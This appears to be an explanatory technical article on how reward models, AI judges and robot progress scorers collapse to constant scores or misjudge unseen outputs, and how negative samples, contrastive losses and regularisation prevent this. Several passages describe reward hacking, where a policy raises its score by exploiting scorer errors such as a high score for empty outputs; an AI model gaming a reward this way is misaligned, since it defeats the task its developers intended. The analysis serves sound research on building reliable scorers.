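# Degenerate solutions in learned reward models and AI judges, and how negative samples and regularisation prevent them

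## Learned scorers and the two ways their training can fail

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that assigns a number or a verdict to another system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's attempt to fold a towel. Developers train scorers to judge qualities they cannot write a rule for, such as the clarity of an explanation. Most scorers read the output together with the prompt, the request that the output answers, because a good reply to one prompt can be useless for another.

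Scorers have three main uses. In reinforcement learning, a scorer can supply the reward, a number for each output the model produces, and training makes outputs with a high reward more likely. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n outputs for the same prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In evaluation, researchers compare several models by scoring their outputs. The model whose outputs the scorer rates is the *policy*, whether or not it is being trained.

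A scorer has reached a *degenerate solution* when it satisfies its training objective without telling good outputs from bad. For example, if the objective measures only how highly the scorer rates correct outputs, a scorer that rates every output highly satisfies it perfectly.

### Kinds of scorer

A *reward model* is a model whose score is used as the reward in reinforcement learning or to choose among outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. They then train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled with which answer people preferred, to widen the gap between the preferred answer's score and the other's. The model's predicted preferences depend only on this gap, so adding 5 to every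 score would not change them, and a score of 3.1 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores.

Outcome verifiers, which Lambert calls outcome reward models, learn from individual solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out is labelled correct. The trained verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct, often after every token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues on grade-school mathematics.

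Process reward models address that weakness by scoring each step of the reasoning. Annotators typically mark a step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a valid step counts as correct even if it doesn't lead to the answer.

An *AI judge* is a language model that gives a verdict on an output, often after some reasoning. It doesn't need special training. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, which instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain its reasoning briefly, and then name the better one or declare a tie. Developers also train models specifically as judges, and this training can fail in the same ways as any other scorer's.

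Whether a scorer learns a degenerate solution depends mostly on whether its training data include bad outputs. Preference pairs always include a worse answer, but a set of independently labelled outputs may contain only correct ones. A verifier trained on such a set can fit it without error by calling everything correct. Robotics teams often have nearly this problem, because most of their recordings show successful attempts.

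### Two failures on one small example

For example, the prompt "17 × 24" might get four outputs. Output A is "408", which is correct. Output B is "398", which is close but wrong. Output C is a fluent paragraph about the history of multiplication that never gives a number. Output D is empty.

A *positive sample* is an output that training pushes the scorer to score high, and here A is the natural choice. A *negative sample* is one that training pushes the scorer to score low, or at least lower than a positive. B, C and D could all be negatives. A scorer can learn to reject C by checking the topic and D by checking the length, but rejecting B takes arithmetic. That makes B a *hard negative*, a wrong output that closely resembles a correct one. A *false negative sample* is a correct output put among the negatives by mistake. For example, a checker that searches for the digits 408 would create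 one by rejecting the answer "four hundred and eight".

The table gives invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three scorers.

| Output | Useful scorer | Constant scorer | Scorer with an error in an unseen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "408" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B: "398" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| C: off topic | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| D: empty | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A *constant scorer* gives nearly the same score to all outputs, or to all outputs for one prompt, and *collapse* is the process of becoming one. Developers can produce a constant scorer by training only on A and other correct answers. A scorer can be constant within each prompt even when its scores vary widely across the data set. For example, it might give 0.9 to every answer to an easy sum and 0.3 to every answer to a hard proof, so its scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones for either prompt.

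Collapse in this sense is different from mode collapse and model collapse. In mode collapse, a generator comes to produce only a few of the many kinds of output in its training data. Model collapse is the decline of generative models over successive generations as each learns from synthetic data produced by earlier models.

A constant scorer gives a policy no signal. If every output to a prompt earns the same reward c, the policy's expected reward is c whatever it produces. Changing the policy cannot change that expected reward, so the gradient, the direction of change that reinforcement learning follows, is zero. Best-of-n selection fails too, because all the outputs tie and the program picks one arbitrarily. A *nearly* constant scorer can be somewhat worse. Some reinforcement-learning methods divide the rewards for a prompt by their spread, and if that spread is only noise, the division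 scales the noise up to the size of a real signal.

The last column shows a different fault. The developers trained this scorer with A as a positive and B and C as negatives, and it separates them well. But the training data included no empty outputs, so D lies in an *unseen region*, meaning outputs unlike any in the training data, where the scorer's scores are unconstrained extrapolation. D could have scored low by luck, but it scored 0.99, higher than the correct answer.

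This scorer gives the policy a signal, but the wrong one. Reinforcement learning will shift the policy towards empty outputs, because an empty output scores higher than the output 408. Picking the highest-scoring of several draws also exposes the fault, and does so more often as the number of draws grows. If 1% of the policy's outputs are empty, the best of a hundred draws is empty whenever at least one of them is, which happens about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Outputs too rare to matter in ordinary use can therefore dominate once training or selection optimises for the score. *Reward hacking* is the general name for a policy gaining score from the scorer's errors rather than from better outputs.

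The constant scorer would fail on a test set of outputs like A, B and C, but the other scorer would get full marks.

### The account from energy-based models

Both faults predate chatbots, and the clearest general account of them comes from work on energy-based models, much of it by Yann LeCun and his collaborators. An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy, to each pair of an input x and a candidate answer y. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) uses low energy to mean high compatibility, so answering a question means searching for the y with the lowest energy. A scorer is an energy-based model with the sign flipped, so a high score corresponds to a low energy.

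Training should give good answers to a prompt low energy and all other answers higher energy. The simplest loss (the quantity that training minimises) is the energy of the correct answer, so training lowers that energy. LeCun and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't raise the energy of any other answer. With some architectures, the result is what they call a "collapsed solution", in which every answer has zero energy and the scorer can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

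Whether this happens depends on how the model computes its energy. In ordinary regression, a network makes one prediction from x, and the energy is the squared distance between that prediction and y. Such a model cannot collapse to the same energy for every y. If training moves the prediction to 408, the energy of 408 is zero and the energy of 398 is 10² = 100, even though training never used 398. However, the model can accept only one answer to each input. Dawid and LeCun (2023) conclude in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that every model able to accept several answers to one input is susceptible to collapse.

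A scorer of text has to be a model of that kind, since "408", "The answer is 408" and "17 × 24 = 408" all deserve a high score. The usual architecture does not prevent a degenerate solution. If the weights in a reward model's final layer are all zero, the model gives every text the same score.

The same theory covers errors in unseen regions, though it gives them less attention. Dawid and LeCun illustrate an energy function with training points on the curve y = x², and note that the data alone do not determine it. Many energy functions are low at those points and differ everywhere else. Their historical example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory that John Hopfield popularised in 1982. It stores patterns of +1s and −1s by lowering their energy, but has no mechanism for raising the energy of other patterns. Such networks develop "spurious minima", low points that do not correspond to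 any training pattern. For example, the energy is a sum of terms −yᵢwᵢⱼyⱼ, where the w's are the learned connections, so flipping every sign in a pattern leaves its energy unchanged. Storing a pattern therefore also stores its sign-flipped copy equally well.

### Two families of remedy

LeCun's 2022 summer-school lectures, *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, sort the remedies for degenerate solutions into contrastive and regularised methods. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) presents the same two as the standard strategies.

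Contrastive training lowers the energy of positives and raises the energy of chosen negatives. It does this through the *contrastive term* of the loss, which compares positives with negatives, so raising every score equally does not reduce the loss. In the example, training would raise the score of A relative to those of B, C and D. LeCun describes the many contrastive methods as different ways to choose the points whose energy is raised, and they work with any architecture.

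Contrastive losses were in use long before anyone applied them to language-model rewards. LeCun's survey of them goes back to a 1993 paper by Bromley and colleagues, and the architecture behind it, a pair of identical networks that compare two inputs, was first used to verify signatures. In *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) trained a network to place similar images close together on a map. They warned that training on similar pairs alone would usually collapse, because a network that puts every image at the same spot makes all the distances zero. To prevent this, they also pushed dissimilar pairs apart until they reached a set distance. Their first experiment, on handwritten 4s and 9s, used 30,000 similar pairs and about 18 million dissimilar ones, about 600 negatives for each positive.

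That ratio suggests the weakness of training with negatives, which correct the scores only where they fall, while the space of possible outputs may be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Dawid and LeCun argue that the number of contrastive samples can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data, so they expect contrastive methods to lose out. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats the objection and trains its models another way.

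A *regularisation term* is a part of the loss that restricts the scorer without using negative samples. In LeCun's scheme, it limits how much of the space can have low energy, so lowering the energy at one point has to raise it somewhere else. Some models have this limit built in. K-means clustering, for instance, can place only a fixed number of centres, and a point far from all of them has high energy whatever the data. Other methods directly penalise giving every input the same energy. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), which trains models of images and video, uses a penalty called VICReg. As Dawid and LeCun explain it, one part of VICReg keeps each internal feature's variance across a batch of examples above a threshold, which a constant feature cannot meet.

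The most familiar kind of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, does not prevent collapse. A constant scorer can have weights of zero, which minimises the penalty.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) goes further than the rest of this literature and concludes that energy-based learning must be contrastive. The regularised methods are a fair counterexample, at least for models of images. Most scorers of language, though, are trained contrastively, and the standard reward model in Lambert's book learns from pairs. LeCun's argument about dimension seems weaker for these scorers than in the setting he had in mind, because a scorer mainly needs negatives that resemble the policy's outputs, which are not random strings of tokens. But reinforcement learning changes those outputs, so the negatives the scorer needs change too.

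The two families can be combined. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probabilistic model, is in effect a contrastive method that raises the energy (lower is better) of every possible answer at once. Dawid and LeCun note that, without regularisation, it makes the energy of the training examples infinitely lower than that of answers only slightly different from them. A scorer trained this way would accept "408" but reject "The answer is 408" because it isn't an exact match. To prevent this, they add regularisation to the contrastive loss.

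## Checking whether a training objective permits a constant score

Developers can check before training whether a loss needs negative samples or regularisation. They replace the scorer in the loss with a constant c and find the c that minimises the loss. If no scorer that separates good outputs from bad could get a lower loss, the objective permits a constant score. If one could, they also check that the gradient at the constant leads towards such a scorer, because training can stall where the gradient vanishes.

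LeCun and Huang (2005), in *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, state that a loss must have no trivial solution, such as one where the best way to minimise it is to give every pair of input and output the same energy. They note that researchers had already run into collapse when they combined neural networks with hidden Markov models, an older kind of statistical model for sequences such as speech.

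### The test on common losses

The table gives results for six cases. A perfect scorer would get a loss of 0, or arbitrarily close to 0, in all of them.

| Loss | Best constant | Loss at that constant |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, correct outputs only | as high as possible | tends to 0 |
| Squared error, every example labelled 5 out of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, 50% of outputs correct | probability 0.5 | 0.693 |
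| Cross-entropy, 95% of outputs correct | probability 0.95 | 0.199 |
| Perceptron loss | any | 0 |
| Pairwise logistic loss | any | 0.693 |

Log loss converts a score s into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the label is "correct". The loss is −ln of the probability given to the true label, measured in nats. If every label is "correct", a constant score c has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ᶜ), which is 0.693 at c = 0, 0.0067 at c = 5 and 0.00005 at c = 10. The slope is negative at every c, so training keeps raising c indefinitely.

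Squared error is worse in one respect, because a constant score can bring the loss to exactly 0. If a robotics team rates its videos from 1 to 5 and every video is a success rated 5, a scorer that always outputs c has a loss of (c − 5)², which is 0 at c = 5. The gradient is also 0 there, so training does not move the scorer away from that constant.

Cross-entropy, the log loss for data with both labels, penalises a constant score by an amount that depends on the share of positives, η. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, write such a loss as η times the average loss on positives plus (1 − η) times the average loss on negatives. A scorer that gives every output the probability q has a loss of −η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = η, where it equals the entropy of the base rate. That minimum is 0.693 nats when half the outputs are correct and 0.199 nats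 when 95% are correct.

Class imbalance makes a constant score nearly optimal, though not optimal, and it also weakens the gradient that moves the scorer away from the constant. Suppose the scorer can use some feature f of the output, with weight w. At the best constant, the slope of the loss in w is −η(1 − η) times the difference between the average f of positives and the average f of negatives, where η is the fraction of positives. The factor η(1 − η) is 0.25 for balanced data and 0.0475, about a fifth of that, when 95% of outputs are correct. At 99% correct it is 0.0099, and the constant's loss is only 0.056 nats.

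A developer might also mistake a falling loss for learning. An untrained scorer that gives every output a score of 0 starts with a loss of 0.693 nats. On data that are 95% correct, it can reduce the loss to 0.199 just by raising every score to 2.94. Weighting the two classes equally brings the lowest loss for a constant score back to 0.693 and restores the stronger gradient, but it can't add kinds of wrong output that are missing from the data.

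A loss that compares answers can still permit a constant score. The perceptron loss is the highest score of any answer minus the score of the correct answer, so a constant scorer gets c − c = 0, the lowest possible value. LeCun and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any mechanism for creating a gap between the correct answer and the others. The pairwise logistic loss, −ln σ(s₁ − s₂) for a better answer with score s₁ and a worse one with score s₂, is 0.693 for every constant scorer and falls below that only when s₁ exceeds s₂. Objectives for AI judges without correctness labels need the same check, because a judge trained only for agreement among its own verdicts can reach perfect agreement by always answering "correct".

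### One gradient step by hand

We can apply a very small scorer, s = b + w·f, to outputs A to D from the multiplication example. The feature f roughly measures how closely an output resembles a correct answer. The term b adds the same amount to every score, so only w can separate outputs. Both b and w start at 0, and the step size is 1.

In positive-only training on A, the slope of the log loss with respect to A's score is −(1 − σ(0)) = −0.5, so the step raises b by 0.5 and w by 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. In pairwise training on A and B, b cancels out of the difference s_A − s_B = w(1.0 − 0.8), so b stays at 0. The step raises w by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

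| Output | f | Score after a positive-only step on A | Score after a pairwise step on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "408" | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| B: "398" | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| C: off topic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| D: empty | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Positive-only training has raised all four scores, including that of the empty output. It has also opened a wider gap between A and B than the pairwise step did (0.10 against 0.02), because the feature happens to be highest for A. If f measured fluency instead, with values of 0.5 for A and 1.0 for the off-topic essay C, a positive-only step on A would give A a score of 0.625 and C a score of 0.75. A pairwise step on A and C would make w negative and rank A above C, with scores of −0.125 and −0.25.

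With the original feature, a thousand positive-only training steps keep the outputs in the right order. But the scorer now gives A a 0.9995 probability of being correct, B 0.999, C 0.997 and the empty output 0.978. Removing b would not reliably fix this, because in a real network any internal feature with the same value for every text can have the same effect.

### A reward of zero everywhere

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. It looks for a reward function under which demonstrated skilled behaviour is optimal, and the demonstrations are all positive samples. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy earns a total of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one. On a task that never ends, any constant reward c has the same effect, because every policy earns c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of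 later rewards.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing in 1998 that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, meaning that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. The all-zero reward is the most extreme of these, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still lists it as the trivial case.

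Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward that best separates the observed policy from other, worse policies, which makes it a contrastive method with the other policies as negatives. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the objective, which adds up the differences in long-run reward between the demonstrated action and each alternative. The reward needs a cap, since otherwise multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the objective by ten. An optional penalty on the size of the reward favours functions that are zero in most states. If the penalty's weight is large enough, it outweighs any separation, and a reward of zero everywhere becomes the best solution again.

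In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) call arbitrary constant rewards that rationalise an expert's behaviour "degenerate solutions". They regularise the policy instead of the reward. If the policy gets a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, the only optimal policy under a constant reward is to act completely at random. A constant reward therefore can't explain an expert who doesn't act completely at random. In the same setting, Cao and colleagues show how to recover the true reward up to an added constant, given demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

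### Scorers that ignore part of their input

A loss that rules out a constant scorer can still permit one that is nearly as useless. Developers can check for this by replacing the scorer in the loss with a function that uses only part of the input.

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The best constant score has a loss of 0.693 nats. A scorer that looks only at the prompt, giving 0.9 to every answer to an easy prompt and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one, has a loss of 0.325 nats, less than half as much, without learning anything about the answers. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes this gain, because any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels.

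The opposite fault is a scorer that ignores the prompt. For example, if "408" is correct for 17 × 24, "400" is correct for 20 × 20, and the negatives are "398" and "390", a scorer can fit the training data perfectly by memorising which strings are good. If the developers add "400" as a negative for 17 × 24 and "408" as a negative for 20 × 20, each of these two strings is correct once and wrong once. The average loss of a scorer that ignores the prompt then can't go below 0.693 nats on those four examples.

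*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is a method for training robots from written instructions. It pairs instructions with unrelated videos and trains the scorer to output zero for these mismatched pairs.

Xu and Denil describe a scorer that is constant only on the policy's outputs. In adversarial imitation learning, a network is trained to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and its output becomes the reward. If the two sets of recordings differ in lighting, the network can separate them by lighting alone, and the robot then gets a low reward whatever it does.

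### A progress scorer that becomes a clock

Many robot reward models estimate progress, the fraction of the task that the robot has completed. The usual training label is t/T for frame t of a successful video with T frames, which needs no annotator. If a model predicts the same score for every frame, the best score is 0.5, with a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. *Am I Done?* (2017), an early paper on predicting progress in videos, calls this constant prediction a trivial solution and notes that it gets a low squared error.

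A clock, meaning a scorer that counts frames and ignores the images, has a lower loss than a constant score. If all the videos have the same length, its loss is exactly 0. If the lengths differ, its best prediction at each frame is the average label of the training videos at that frame. With one video of 10 frames and another of 20, the labels at frame 5 are 0.5 and 0.25, so the clock predicts 0.375. If the robot in a new video drops the cup halfway through and then stands still, the clock's score keeps rising.

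de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, measured how far counting gets a model on ordinary activity videos. They replaced every frame with random noise, so that recurrent networks, which carry a memory from frame to frame, could learn only from the number of frames so far. These networks matched the frame-counting baseline. Given the real videos, most of the networks failed to beat it. On a set of cooking videos, two recurrent networks did worse with real frames than a constant 0.5, apparently because they had memorised details of the training videos. The exception was a set of 80 surgery videos, where the same two networks slightly beat the baseline, perhaps because the instruments in view indicate the stage of the operation.

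These results show that a clock scores very well on this objective, so a low error is poor evidence that a model uses the content of the video. They don't show that networks trained on real video learn to behave like clocks, since several did worse than a clock. De Boer and colleagues also trained on segments with random start points and speeds, which makes the frame count useless.

Some architectures make it easier for a progress scorer to learn to track elapsed time instead of progress. Transformers usually receive a positional embedding with each input, which encodes its place in the sequence. Zhang and colleagues warn that a scorer with such an embedding on every frame can "cheat" by reading progress from it, so they attach one only to the first frame. Their mismatched pairs, which combine a video with the wrong instruction and a target of zero, don't solve this problem. If a scorer ignores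 the instruction and sees each video equally often with a right and a wrong one, its best prediction at frame t of T is half of t/T, with a mean squared error of 1/12. But a scorer that checks whether the video matches the instruction, and then counts frames, has zero error.

Removing all information about time would cause other problems. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that the current image may not be enough to judge progress, which can depend on earlier actions and on whether the robot has undone a step. *Event2Reward* (2026) gives its model the instruction, the first frame, a short recent history and sometimes an image of the goal. It also trains the model to predict whether progress is rising, stable or falling, and a model that tracked only elapsed time would get the stable and falling cases wrong.

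It isn't clear how much of this fault remains in current models. *Robometer* (2026), which trains a general robot reward model with comparisons between trajectories, reports that predicted progress drops sharply after a spill and levels off when the robot stalls. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which proposes a rival model, reports that Robometer's predictions stayed high after a robot had brought a bowl close to a drawer and then moved away. Both findings come from individual examples, so they don't show how often either behaviour occurs. A high score after a failure also doesn't prove that a model only tracks elapsed time, because a model that scores the furthest stage reached would behave the same way.

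### Which architectures can collapse

Plain regression cannot collapse, as seen earlier with the energies of 408 and 398. NYU's *Energy-Based Models*, a project page from LeCun's group, compares plain regression with a design that can collapse. Both networks are trained on the same points from y = x² with the same squared loss, but only the regression network learns the function.

The second design feeds x to one network and y to another and uses the distance between their outputs as the energy. Nothing fixes the shape of this energy. Both networks learned to output the same constant for every input, so the energy became zero everywhere.

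Dawid and LeCun describe two more designs that can collapse. A latent-variable model has an extra hidden input for information about y that x does not contain. The model can ignore x and use whichever hidden input reproduces y exactly, whatever y is. An autoencoder compresses y and reconstructs it, and its energy is the reconstruction error. If it learns only to copy y, it reconstructs every y perfectly, including kinds that were not in the training data.

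Regression prevents a constant score when the model predicts the answer, such as "408", and scores each candidate by its distance from that prediction. A reward model trained by squared error to output a rating of 5 also uses regression, but it predicts the score itself, and nothing stops it from predicting 5 for everything.

### Whether pretraining prevents collapse

Developers usually start from a pretrained model that can already distinguish an arithmetic answer from an empty string, so collapse might seem purely theoretical.

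The small scorer can similarly start with the outputs in the right order, with b = 0 and w = 1, so that each output's score equals its f. It is then trained by squared error on two correct outputs, A (f = 1.0) and "The answer is 408" (f = 0.7), both labelled 1. Only b = 1 and w = 0 fits both labels exactly, and this makes the scorer constant. The next table shows gradient descent on half the summed squared error, with a step size of 0.1.

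| Output | Start | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "408" | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| B: "398" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| C: off topic | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| D: empty | 0 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The head start delays the collapse, so a developer who stops after 100 steps still has a usable ranking. But nothing in the objective opposes the drift. In this example the objective causes it, because the quickest way to give two different correct outputs the same score is to stop using the feature in which they differ. If A were the only positive, the scorer would fit its data from the start and wouldn't change. Real sets of correct outputs vary in many features, including some that help to identify wrong outputs.

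The NYU demonstration supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Its second design started from a random surface that wasn't flat, and training flattened it. The networks were tiny and had no pretraining, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a large model would lose the differences between its scores.

Freezing the pretrained part of a model preserves its features but does not ensure that the layers trained on top use them. Zhang and colleagues freeze their image and language encoders and train only a small transformer, which they expected to rely on positional codes as a shortcut. Finding out how far a large pretrained scorer drifts in a training run of ordinary length takes experiments, such as the ablation of negative examples in RoboReward, a robot reward model.

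## Choosing a contrastive loss

Developers usually choose one of four losses that compare positives with negatives. In the table, s₊ is the score of a positive, s₋ is the score of a negative, and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. Training moves each score against the slope of the loss, so a score with a negative slope rises.

| Loss | Formula | Slope in s₊ | Slope in s₋ | Loss of a constant scorer |
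|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln σ(s₊) for a positive, −ln(1 − σ(s₋)) for a negative | σ(s₊) − 1 | σ(s₋) | 0.693 on balanced data |
| Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(s₊ − s₋) | −σ(s₋ − s₊) | σ(s₋ − s₊) | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| Hinge with margin m | max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋)) | −1 while the gap is below m, then 0 | 1 while the gap is below m, then 0 | m |
| InfoNCE with K negatives | −ln p₊, where p₊ = exp(s₊) / (sum of exp(s) over all K + 1 outputs) | p₊ − 1 | p₋, the negative's own share of the sum | ln(K + 1), or 2.08 for K = 7 |

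A scorer that separates the training data can achieve a loss below the value in the last column for all four losses. The losses differ in the data they need and in which properties of the scores they leave undetermined.

### Cross-entropy for labelled outputs

Cross-entropy needs outputs labelled correct or incorrect, but they don't have to be paired. When the loss is minimised, σ(s) is the probability that an output with score s is correct, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of being correct for any prompt. A developer can therefore reject every output that scores below a fixed threshold. The other three losses give no basis for such a threshold.

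The scorer's probability is accurate only for the mix of outputs in its training data. Suppose half the training outputs were correct, but the policy is right only 10% of the time. The odds of a correct answer are then a ninth of what they were in training, so an output that the scorer puts at 50% has a 10% chance of being correct. Subtracting ln 9, about 2.2, from every score corrects the probabilities if the outputs are otherwise similar.

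Lambert gives two versions of the loss for text. One copies the solution's label onto every token and averages the losses, while the other averages the token scores and applies the loss once. The per-token version usually can't reach zero, because a correct and a wrong solution may both begin with the same tokens, such as "17 × 24 =". The best prediction for those tokens is then 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats per token. A high loss on early tokens is therefore not a sign of collapse.

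As the previous section showed, a scorer can lower its cross-entropy by learning only which prompts are easy, but this does not lower a loss that compares answers to the same prompt.

### Bradley-Terry and hinge losses for pairs

The Bradley-Terry model (1952) gives each item a strength p > 0 and sets the probability that i beats j to pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If p = exp(s), dividing the top and bottom by exp(sᵢ) turns this into σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). The loss is the negative natural log of the probability that the model gives to the observed preference. Some code writes it in the equivalent form ln(1 + exp(s₋ − s₊)), where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the preferred and rejected items.

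The slope of the loss is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.119 at a gap of 2 and 0.0067 at a gap of 5, so training concentrates on pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly or only just correctly. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.0067 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches zero. If a scorer ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so the gaps grow without limit.

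Disagreement among the labels for a pair would stop this growth. If people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, the loss is smallest when A scores ln 3, about 1.1, higher than B. With only one label per pair, a flexible scorer can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

A developer can also limit the gap by restricting scores to the range 0 to 1, but then the loss can't fall below 0.313, even for a perfect scorer. Dividing the gap by a temperature τ below 1 lets the loss fall further. With τ = 0.1, a gap of 1 counts as 10.

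The hinge loss stops training on a pair once the gap between its scores reaches the margin m. With m = 1, the useful scorer from the first example, which gave A 0.95 and B 0.10, has a loss of 0.15 on that pair. With m = 0, the hinge becomes the perceptron loss, and a constant scorer has zero loss. The size of m matters only relative to the range of scores the network can produce. If nothing limits that range, a scorer that meets a margin of 1 can meet a margin of 10 by multiplying its scores by ten.

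#### Scores from different prompts

Both pairwise losses depend only on the difference between scores for the same prompt, so they stay the same if every score for one prompt shifts by one constant and every score for another prompt shifts by a different constant. This property is called *shift invariance*. For example, a reward model might score right and wrong answers to 17 × 24 at 3 and 1, and right and wrong proofs of a hard theorem at −4 and −6. The loss on each pair is 0.127, but a threshold at 0 would accept both answers to the multiplication and reject both proofs.

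The scores are still suitable for best-of-n selection, which compares answers to one prompt. Ranking prompts by their scores, or filtering a mixed data set with one threshold, needs more care because it compares scores across prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers picked low-scoring prompts for training from a pool that included mathematics, coding and creative writing. Reward scores had different distributions in different domains, so the researchers normalised them within each domain before choosing.

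Insensitivity to reward scale can also be useful. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a robot reward model on top of a pretrained vision model, uses a pairwise logistic loss because it works with any reward scale. The pairs can come from numerical rewards, success labels or the order of frames in a demonstration. With frame order, however, a scorer that can count frames can rank every pair from a successful video correctly, so the clock from the previous section gets a low loss here too.

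### InfoNCE and noise-contrastive estimation

InfoNCE compares one positive with K negatives. With K = 1, it is the Bradley-Terry loss. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this connection to treat reward-model training as contrastive learning with one negative.

With more negatives, the softmax, which converts scores into shares that add up to 1, determines how much each one counts. Suppose a scorer gives A, B, C and D from the multiplication example scores of 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. Their shares are 0.56, 0.34, 0.08 and 0.03, and the loss is 0.58, against 1.39 for a constant scorer. The slope of the loss with respect to A's score is −0.44. The slopes for the negatives add up to 0.44, and B, the hard negative, accounts for about three quarters of that, while the empty output has almost no effect. The same weighting makes false negatives harmful,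 because a correct answer among the negatives tends to have a high score and so gets most of the downward pressure.

InfoNCE comes from noise-contrastive estimation, a method for fitting probability models (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010, *Noise-contrastive estimation*). Such a model has the form p(y) = exp(s(y))/Z. The normalising constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is the sum of exp(s) over every possible output, and this sum usually has too many terms to compute. The method avoids the sum by mixing each real example with K samples from a known noise distribution q and training a classifier to tell real from noise. If p is the true distribution of the data, the probability that y is real is p(y)/(p(y) + K·q(y)). The classifier uses this formula with exp(s(y) + c) in place of p(y), and learns c, which stands for −ln Z, along with the other parameters.

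Gutmann illustrates this in *NCE and its Generalizations* with a bell curve of unknown width and height, using ten noise samples for each data point. The classifier recovers both the width and the height. As the number of noise samples per data point grows, the method approaches the accuracy of maximum likelihood, which would use Z directly.

Prompts complicate this, because each prompt x has its own normalising constant Z(x). *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) explains that this variation can make the binary method converge to the wrong model. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) analyses a ranking version, in which the classifier picks the real output from a group of K + 1 outputs for the same prompt, and proves that this version converges to the right model for any K ≥ 1. Z(x) is the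 same for the whole group, so it cancels. But this also leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, as in Bradley-Terry.

InfoNCE is the ranking version without a correction for how often each noise sample occurs. Its ideal score is ln(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) plus a constant for the prompt, so the choice of negatives affects the scores of correct answers. Suppose half the positives are "408" and half are "The answer is 408". The negatives are unfiltered samples from a policy that writes the first answer 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. The ideal scorer then scores the second answer ln 10 (about 2.3) higher than the first, although both are correct. Removing correct answers from the negatives prevents this. If the developer knows q, subtracting ln q(y|x) from the score inside the training loss also removes the difference.

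### Why maximum likelihood is contrastive

Maximum likelihood seems to use only positives, since it raises the probability of the training data. The negatives enter through the normalising constant. For a model p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y))/Z(x), the log-probability of a training example is

ln p(y|x) = s(x,y) − ln Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(s(x,y′)) over all possible outputs y′.

The gradient of ln Z(x) with respect to the model's parameters is the sum of exp(s(x,y′))·∇s(x,y′), divided by Z(x). But exp(s(x,y′))/Z(x) is the probability that the model gives to y′, so this is the average of ∇s over outputs drawn from the model. The full gradient is therefore

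∇ ln p(y|x) = ∇s(x,y) − (average of ∇s(x,y′) over the model's own samples y′).

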